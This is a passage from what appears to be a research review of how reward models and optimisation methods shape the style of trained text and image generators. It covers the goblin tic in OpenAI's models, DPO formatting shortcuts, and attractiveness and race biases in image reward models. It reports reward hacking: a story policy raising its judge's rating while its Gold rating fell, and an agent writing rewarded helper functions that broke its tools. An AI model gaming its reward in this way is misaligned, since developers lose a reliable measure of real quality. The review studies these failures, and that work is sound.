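Thinking judges agreed with Gold more often than Answer-Only judges on the human stories at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the Answer-Only judge reached the higher peak rating. The average difference was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67 per cent. In a separate test, an early version of a Thinking judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3 per cent.

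Between steps 320 and 460, one policy's rating from the 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge that trained it also rose steadily, from 1,808 to 1,972, while its Gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The ratings are on different scales, so only their directions can be compared, but these show that the policy had learned something that raised its judge's rating and not Gold's.

These results depend heavily on Gold. Gold is an Answer-Only Qwen3 model, so it and the Answer-Only judges may share preferences that have little to do with good writing. When a much larger Qwen3 model compared stories from the best policies in two of the settings, it preferred the Answer-Only policy's story in only 42 of 80 pairs. No people judged the final stories.

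Raychev and colleagues suggest that as a policy's stories become less like the human ones, fine-tuned judges may increasingly share the preferences of their base models. This is a reasonable guess because reward models seem to fall back on their base models' preferences where comparisons are missing. If the guess is right, a policy trained for long enough would take on Qwen3's preferences in fiction more than Reddit's. The team proposes comparing Gold with the model it was fine-tuned from, on human stories and on early and late stories from the policies. They haven't run this test, and their existing ratings can't replace it.

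The study contains one striking change in style. At its best-rated point, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained by an Answer-Only judge of the same size began 94 per cent of its stories with the same line. Gold still rated these stories highly. The policy trained by the matching Thinking judge repeated lines less often, so the judges may have had different preferences.

But each judge was used in only one run, and the policy might have found a successful opening early and then repeated it. Training the policy again with the same judge would help separate these explanations. If the policy settled on the same opening line, the judge probably prefers it. If it settled on a different one, training would still have caused the repetition, but the choice of line would have been due to chance.

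Within each setting, the experiment used the same starting policy, but the judges differed in accuracy and in how they were trained. It also reports style for two settings, and only at each policy's best-rated point. The results show that a judge's accuracy on human stories is a poor guide to what a policy will learn from it, but they don't show how much of a policy's style comes from its judge.

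### Style shortcuts in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, but the policy's implicit reward can still learn to favour a style. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) examines a cheap way of building comparisons in which a larger language model always writes the chosen answer and a smaller one the rejected answer. Nobody judges the answers, so any difference in the two models' styles helps to predict which answer is "preferred".

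They work out how much a single feature reveals. Let p_c be the share of the larger model's answers that contain lists and p_r the share for the smaller model. If the answers are independent, a rule that looks only for lists, guessing when both or neither answer has one, picks the chosen answer with probability

½ + ½·|p_c − p_r|.

If the larger model writes lists 60 per cent of the time and the smaller one 20 per cent, the rule is right 70 per cent of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce this figure.

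A shortcut can also exist within subjects even when both models use a feature equally often overall. Suppose the larger model uses lists in 80 per cent of mathematics answers and 20 per cent of coding answers, while the smaller model does the reverse. Lists then don't predict the chosen answer overall, but within each subject their presence or absence identifies it 80 per cent of the time. A language model can easily tell mathematics from code, so it can use the shortcut.

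To test how strong such shortcuts are in practice, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the chosen answers to school mathematics problems from formatting alone, using two pairs of language models. On a scale where 50 per cent is guessing and 100 per cent is perfect separation, it scored 83 per cent for one pair and 100 per cent for the other. The second pair's comparisons can't separate the effect of better mathematics from that of different formatting, just as the short-prose assistant's comparisons can't separate the effect of caveats from that of length.

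Policies trained on preference data from a single pair of models learned to tell chosen answers from rejected ones more easily than policies trained on the original dataset, which used many models and a language-model judge. Their accuracy on the training pairs was about 27 per cent higher, but they improved less on benchmarks. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the original data raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average.

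The researchers then drew answers from nine language models and ranked the models by benchmark results, so that no one model's formatting consistently marked the chosen answer. Average scores improved for three of the four policies they trained but stayed well below those from the original dataset. The improvement supports the shortcut explanation but doesn't prove it, because changing the generators also changes the quality and content of the answers.

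Curci and colleagues also leave open whether the policies adopted the larger model's style, because they measured benchmark scores and did not count formatting features in the trained policies' answers. Direct preference optimisation raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, and both come from other models. A policy could therefore learn to score the larger model's formatting higher and still rarely use it in its own answers.

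### The spread of goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains the best-documented style change in a deployed language model, in which the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures often in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed it mention a few creatures asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits. The check showed that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

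The company didn't find this alarming until GPT-5.4 produced an even larger increase. This time, the mentions were concentrated among users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy", whose prompt instructed the model to use playful language and acknowledge the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

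The prompt explained some of the playfulness, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures, doing so in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited.

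OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as mentions increased under that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. To take invented numbers, if mentions rose from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100 Nerdy responses, they might also have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 ordinary ones, which would be hard to notice.

A real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so a reward that applies only to Nerdy prompts can also change other responses. Training had apparently made creature words more likely in general. The formula for the ideal policy doesn't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately. An audit that scores answers only where a reward applies could therefore underestimate how much the reward changes responses elsewhere.

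*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem on a much smaller scale. Early in training, code that contained helper functions tended to pass more tests and earn higher rewards. The policy then began writing elaborate helper functions even where they broke the tool. The tool broke because the function name in its description no longer matched any function in the code. The paper attributes this behavior to the policy carrying a rewarded style into the wrong setting, but doesn't test this explanation by changing the reward.

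Mentions of goblins also spread through training on a model's own outputs. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain a verbal tic, the tic becomes more common, and developers then use the model's answers as examples for further training. The examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins and an unusual number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

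OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although it launched without a Nerdy personality, it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids any mention of creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when an OpenAI researcher asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin, though the model may just have drawn the unicorn badly.

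The case is good evidence that a style preference in a reward can reach a deployed policy, spread beyond the setting where the reward applied, and reappear in a later model. It is much weaker evidence about underspecification. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward was learned from human comparisons, and it could also have come from a language model following written instructions about playfulness. If people did compare playful answers, they may have liked the goblins, which would make the preference a learned bias.

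The company also did not report training a second reward model with another seed to see whether it would favour creatures too. The audit compared answers that contained the words with answers that didn't, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how playful they were. Adding and removing the word "goblin" while keeping the rest of the answer fixed would have shown how much the word itself affected the reward.

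### A study that found no clear effect of instruction tuning

The conclusion of *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) seems to conflict with the goblin case. The study counts 24 features, including headings, lists, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into", in 1,000 outputs from each model. It divides each feature's frequency by its frequency in a large sample of human-written text, so a ratio of 1 means the model uses the feature as often as people do. For four models, it compares the pretrained version with the instruction-tuned one.

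| Model | Mean ratio before | Mean ratio after | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

Three of the four ratios more than doubled, though none of the differences is statistically significant. Mahapatra concludes that alignment training doesn't make models' style diverge further from human writing, but the table doesn't support that conclusion. A p-value of 0.26 means only that the test couldn't rule out chance.

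The test probably had little power because the average combines features with very different ratios. The instruction-tuned OLMo model used headings about 2,100 times as often as the human text did. If all 24 features have equal weight, headings alone account for about 87 of the mean ratio of 104.6. One extreme feature can greatly increase the mean, but it also adds so much variance that the p-value can be large.

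Even a precise finding of no average change would be weak evidence about whether language models inherit their reward model's style preferences. If a reward model leads the policy to use more lists and fewer semicolons, the policy's style changes, but its average ratio may hardly move. Instruction tuning also includes much more than optimisation against a reward model. Of the four instruction-tuned models, the study describes only the two Llama models as also having had RLHF, and it doesn't include versions of them from just before and just after that stage.

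The study does offer an alternative explanation for some of the lists. Users mostly ask chatbots to explain things, and explanatory writing contains more lists and headings than other text. Even a model that had learned human writing perfectly would therefore use more of them than the average web page does. For this reason, an inheritance experiment must compare a policy with its own earlier version on the same prompts, rather than with human text of all kinds.

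### Habits and stable preferences

A policy that writes more lists after training may have acquired only a habit, which a little further training could reverse. A stable preference would continue without the reward, appear in settings where the reward never applied, and survive training against it. A policy could have some of these properties without the others, so each needs its own test.

Continuing without the reward is the least informative of the three. Suppose the assistant now writes lists in 51 per cent of its responses, and its developers train it further with a reward that doesn't depend on format. If the KL penalty measures distance from the policy at the start of this stage, the ideal share of lists stays at 51 per cent. If it still measures distance from the original policy, the ideal share returns to 8 per cent. The same policy could therefore appear to have a lasting preference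 or a temporary habit, depending on which reference policy the developers choose.

A model is more likely to have a preference for a style if the style also appears outside the context where it was trained. The goblins appeared even without the Nerdy prompt, but both settings involved choosing words in conversation. It would be stronger evidence of a preference if a policy trained to write lists also turned paragraphs into lists when asked only to correct their spelling, or picked lists when asked to judge other models' answers.

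The policy's judgements also matter because developers often build a new reward model from an existing policy. If one round of training teaches the policy to write lists often, the next round's reward model could score lists higher, even if no rater had ever compared a list with a paragraph.

Any change in style takes some effort to undo, so testing whether the preference for lists survives retraining requires a control. The developers could fine-tune a second copy of the starting policy on examples, without any reward, until it used lists 51 per cent of the time. They could then train both copies on the same few hundred comparisons in which prose wins. If the copy trained with the reward returned to prose more slowly, or drifted back to lists during later, unrelated training, reinforcement learning would have produced more than an ordinary habit.

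The return of the goblins in GPT-5.5 doesn't meet this standard. Its fine-tuning data were full of creature words, so the model could have learned the habit from them, and OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 started from weights that already had it. A better test would take a model that already has the habit and train it only on filtered data, without the Nerdy reward.

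## Evidence from image generators trained on aesthetic scores

Researchers who study image generators often tune one public generator against several released reward models, or against one reward model using several methods. Studies of language models rarely do either. The image work can therefore help show which parts of a policy's style come from the reward model and which come from the optimisation method. Image prompts also leave a lot unspecified. When someone asks only for a shark, the generator has to choose whether to make a painting or a photograph.

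### How image reward models learn and what their raters judged

An image reward model takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a score. Developers generally train it like a text reward model, using people's choices between two images made from the same prompt (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*).

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes four widely used reward models. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a linear layer on top of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. It was trained on ratings of single images, not on comparisons, and its score does not depend on the prompt. PickScore also starts from CLIP, and was trained on the choices of people who typed prompts into a web application and picked between the images it returned. HPS (Human Preference Score, which has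 several versions) was trained on annotators' rankings of images from ten generators. ImageReward was trained on the judgments of annotators who first rated each image on several scales and then ranked the set.

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) point out in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* that the raters' instructions also differed. PickScore's users were told to "Click the image you personally prefer." HPS's annotators had to weigh personal aesthetic appeal, match to the prompt and image quality. ImageReward's annotators were told to rank images by match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and their instructions didn't mention personal taste.

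Most of the generators in these studies are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each step until an image remains. DDPO, a form of reinforcement learning, treats each step as an action and rewards the whole sequence with the final image's score. AlignProp and DRaFT also calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score, which is possible because the reward model is a neural network. They pass this information back through the last few steps to adjust the generator's weights. Developers can add a KL penalty to any of these methods, but those using DDPO or AlignProp often stop training early instead. ReNO leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts each image's starting noise to raise its score.

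### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, telling them that all the faces were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by fidelity or quality and others by aesthetic preference, and all of them later rated how attractive each face was. Among the real photographs in each set, people under both instructions tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028).

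To see whether reward models share this preference, the researchers took 100 photographs and used an editing model to change one of 40 facial attributes at a time. They then correlated the strength of each edit with the score.

| Reward model | Correlation with attractiveness | Strongest other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby (−0.58) |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young (0.56) |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face (0.47) |
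| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose (0.49) |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |

For these scores, every image had the same caption, "a photo of a face". When a language model wrote a separate caption for each image, ImageReward's correlation with attractiveness disappeared, while the correlations for the other four generally shrank but persisted. Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward's instructions may be the reason.

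The reward models' preference for attractive faces looks like a bias learned from human comparisons. Any two faces are likely to differ in attractiveness, so comparisons of faces contain plenty of evidence about it, and people in the new study also tended to prefer attractive faces. CLIP is an unlikely source, because attractiveness isn't among the five attributes most strongly correlated with its scores. However, the researchers didn't check the original comparisons, which would have been the most direct test.

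The reason ImageReward differs is much less certain. It used different images and annotators, and its annotators rated each image before ranking, which may have made them look more carefully. The user study shows that the wording of the instructions can change people's rankings, but nobody has trained the same base model on rankings of the same images under both instructions.

Other attributes may be better candidates for an undetermined preference. HPSv2.1 scores faces with bushy eyebrows higher (0.48), though probably few annotators were thinking about eyebrows. CLIP has the same preference (0.33), so HPSv2.1 could have inherited it. But HPSv3 also has it (0.38), despite starting from a different vision-language model. Perhaps the editing model improves something else in the image when it thickens the eyebrows. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may change more than the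 intended attribute. For attractiveness, they also tested unedited photographs from two datasets, and HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each.

A reward model can also favor attractive faces when the prompt asks for unattractive ones. The researchers used ReNO with HPSv2.1 on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". For one generator, PixArt-α, average attractiveness as estimated by a separate model rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. HPSv2.1 gave the attractive faces higher scores even though it takes the prompt as input.

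Training the generator's weights had a similar effect. Faces became more attractive when the team tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 against HPSv2.1 with AlignProp, and when they tuned another generator against PickScore with DRaFT. Because the reward model, generator and method all differed between these two runs, we can't tell from them how much the choice of reward model mattered. The researchers also didn't tune a generator against ImageReward, so we don't know whether a reward model with a weaker preference for attractive faces would have changed the generator's faces less.

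### Varied people who converge

Abdel Magid and colleagues come closer to isolating the reward model's effect. For each of several occupations, they looked for starting noise that made a generator produce a person of a chosen race and gender from a prompt that specified neither, such as "a photo of a doctor". They then ran ReNO from that noise with different reward models, using three generators. Changing the person's race or gender would not have made the image match the prompt any better.

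Among images that initially showed someone who wasn't White, a classifier labelled 89.2 per cent as White after optimisation with HPS, 76.1 per cent with ImageReward and 36.2 per cent with CLIP. Images that initially showed White people almost always still did afterwards. PickScore produced the largest increase in sexualised images. The share that a classifier flagged as sexualised rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

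The unusual starting noise may have been unstable, so that any optimisation would have returned the generator to the kind of doctor it usually produces. ReNO's term for keeping the noise typical could contribute to this. But when the researchers minimised the score instead, non-White people mostly stayed non-White, which makes the reward a better explanation than general drift. The classifier is a weaker part of the evidence because it relies on CLIP's features, and CLIP is also one of the models being optimised and the starting point for HPS.

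Abdel Magid and colleagues cite earlier work that found non-neutral racial and gender preferences in the HPS and PickScore datasets, so raters' choices probably explain some of the reward models' preferences. A rough calculation suggests that even if generators nearly always draw White doctors, a dataset can contain enough mixed pairs, in which only one image shows a White person, to learn a preference from. If 95 per cent of the people in generated images are White and the two images in a pair are independent, about 10 per cent of pairs showing people are mixed. ImageReward's dataset has about 120,000 comparisons. If a tenth of them show people, more than 1,000 are mixed, which is enough to estimate an average preference with a standard error of about 0.06.

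That is enough to estimate an overall preference, but not necessarily to identify its cause. If the generators drew White faces more convincingly, raters who cared only about quality would have favoured those images, and the reward model could have attributed part of that preference to race. Estimates for particular occupations would be much less precise. With 100 comparisons of doctors, only about ten would be mixed, and the standard error would be about 0.6.

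On matched images that differed mainly in race or gender, reward models tended to score women higher for jobs that more women hold, according to United States employment statistics. Raters may have shared these expectations, but a base model could also have learned them from captioned photographs, much as language models seem to pass on a preference for common words. We can't tell which source matters more without knowing how often raters compared a man with a woman for each occupation.

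ImageReward has the weakest preference for attractive faces in one study but the second-strongest tendency towards White faces in the other. Asking raters to judge fidelity may reduce one preference without affecting another. Calling a reward model generally "less biased" based on one attribute is therefore risky.

### A painting or a photograph at the same score

A tuned generator's style doesn't come only from the reward model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show this in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION aesthetic score with two methods, AlignProp and DDPO, using the names of 45 animals as prompts. They then compared the images from each method when both had reached a score of about 7.

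AlignProp's animal images all had the same painting style. DDPO's animal images looked like photographs, with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even when the prompt was "shark" or "fish". Both generators started from the same model and optimised the same reward, the score from an aesthetic predictor. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the predictor favours a mixture of painterly and photographic features. A developer who saw only AlignProp's images might have concluded that it prefers paintings.

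Neither result simply reflects the reward. If paintings and photographs earn the same scores, the ideal policy under a KL penalty keeps the generator's original mixture of the two. Without the penalty, the objective doesn't favour that mixture. A generator can reach an average score of 7 with only paintings of animals, only photographs, or some of each, and the optimisation method influences which it produces.

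It is unclear why AlignProp led to paintings and DDPO to photographs. DDPO can reinforce only images that the generator has already sampled, so it may amplify a type of photograph that scored well early on. AlignProp passes the reward model's pixel-level signal back through the last steps of generation, which might make it better at changing texture and brushwork.

The comparison is also fairly weak evidence, because it describes selected images from one random seed and Zhang and colleagues were using it to argue for their own method. Repeated runs might show that AlignProp sometimes settles on photographs. That would still count against attributing the style to the reward model alone, but the explanation would then include chance as well as the training method.

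Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence on a related question in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, using three seeds for each method. They measured diversity as the average distance between images in the features of DreamSim, a model of visual similarity. In one experiment, they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a limited number of queries to the aesthetic predictor. SEIKO, an existing method, reached an aesthetic score of 7.80 and a diversity of 0.24, while their new method reached 7.87 and 0.53. Both methods used a KL penalty.

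The difference in diversity is large compared with the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.13 for SEIKO and 0.02 for the new method. ImageReward, which the researchers used to check whether images still matched their prompts, averaged −1.69 for SEIKO and 1.14 for the new method. The two methods did not optimise exactly the same scores, because each trained its own substitute for the aesthetic predictor from the queries it made. In a separate experiment with direct access to the reward, however, DRaFT also reached high aesthetic scores but lost much of its diversity, and DDPO lost diversity quickly without reaching comparable scores.

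A reward model that scores one image at a time can't penalise a generator for producing the same picture repeatedly. Kang and colleagues measured how similar the final images were, but not whether different seeds led to the same style, so the style that remained may have been due to chance.

### What one aesthetic score leaves out

More recently, Su and colleagues tuned two generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and SANA, with the same reinforcement learning method but different reward models. They describe samples from runs with ImageReward, HPSv3 and their own new reward model. Images from the ImageReward run were less sharp and less polished. The other two runs produced crisp, appealing images, but the generator trained with HPSv3 tended to produce photorealistic, conventionally attractive faces whatever the prompt. Given a prompt for a flat vector logo on a white background, it produced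 a realistic portrait on a black background.

This supports the finding about attractive faces, although it rests on only a few printed examples. It also shows why a measure of overall appeal is a poor test of style. A logo and a portrait can be equally attractive, so an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt can rate the portrait as highly as the logo even when the prompt asked for a logo.

The LAION predictor shows this limitation clearly. It scores an image as w·h plus a constant, where h is the list of features CLIP computes for the image and w is a fixed list of weights. Any change in h at right angles to w leaves the score the same. CLIP computes hundreds of features, so there are hundreds of independent ways to change an image's features without changing its score. Averaging scores over many images loses more information. A generator whose images all score 7 has the same average as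 one that produces equal numbers of paintings that score 8 and photographs that score 6.

Su and colleagues trained one version of their new reward model on ImageReward's human comparisons alone, and another on the same comparisons plus about 37,000 pairs that showed one image with two different captions, only one of them correct. Both versions agreed with people on 66.3 per cent of held-out comparisons, so that measure didn't reveal a difference in how well they recognised objects, positions and numbers. On tests of that ability, the first scored 78.4 per cent and the second 85.3 per cent.

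The added pairs can't directly teach a preference for any style, because both sides contain the same image. If the reward model adds g(x) to its score for image x under every caption, g(x) cancels within the pair. The prompt constant that cancels in ordinary comparisons is harmless, but g(x) could be a bonus for paintings, which would change what the generator draws. Su and colleagues report that the added pairs preserved aesthetic quality, but quality could stay the same while a preference between painting and photography changed through shared features.

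### What carries over to text

Several of these lessons apply almost unchanged to language models. Reward models for text also usually score one answer at a time, so they can't detect that a policy begins nearly every story with the same line. The wording of raters' instructions could matter too. Raters who judge whether an answer is accurate may respond less to its layout than raters who pick the answer they like, although the study of faces can't show how much less.

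The painting result is mostly a warning about interpreting trained policies. If a chatbot writes more lists after training, its reward model may have scored lists higher, but the optimisation method might also have produced them when several formats were equally rewarded. Comparing reward models is informative only when the optimisation method stays the same. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) used that design across text and image tasks, starting each set of runs from one model and changing only the reward. Its aim was to combine the resulting models, not to find out where a style came from.

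The size of the image effects probably doesn't carry over to text. AlignProp can make every pixel slightly more painterly, but a language model chooses separate words, so a paragraph can't be pushed slightly towards being a list in the same direct way. Reinforcement learning for text works more like DDPO, which learns from the scores of whole samples. ReNO has no close equivalent in ordinary chatbot training, because it searches for a high-scoring version of one image and leaves the generator itself unchanged. Its results show the direction in which a reward model pushes outputs when the search is strong, but a policy trained with a KL penalty might move much less.

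The image studies also don't meet the test for inheritance, which compares policies trained against equally accurate reward models. HPS and ImageReward are about equally accurate, at 65.7 and 65.1 per cent on ImageReward's own test comparisons, but they learned from different raters looking at different images. If a generator trained against one makes faces more attractive or changes a doctor's race more often than a generator trained against the other, some of the difference may reflect what those raters chose.
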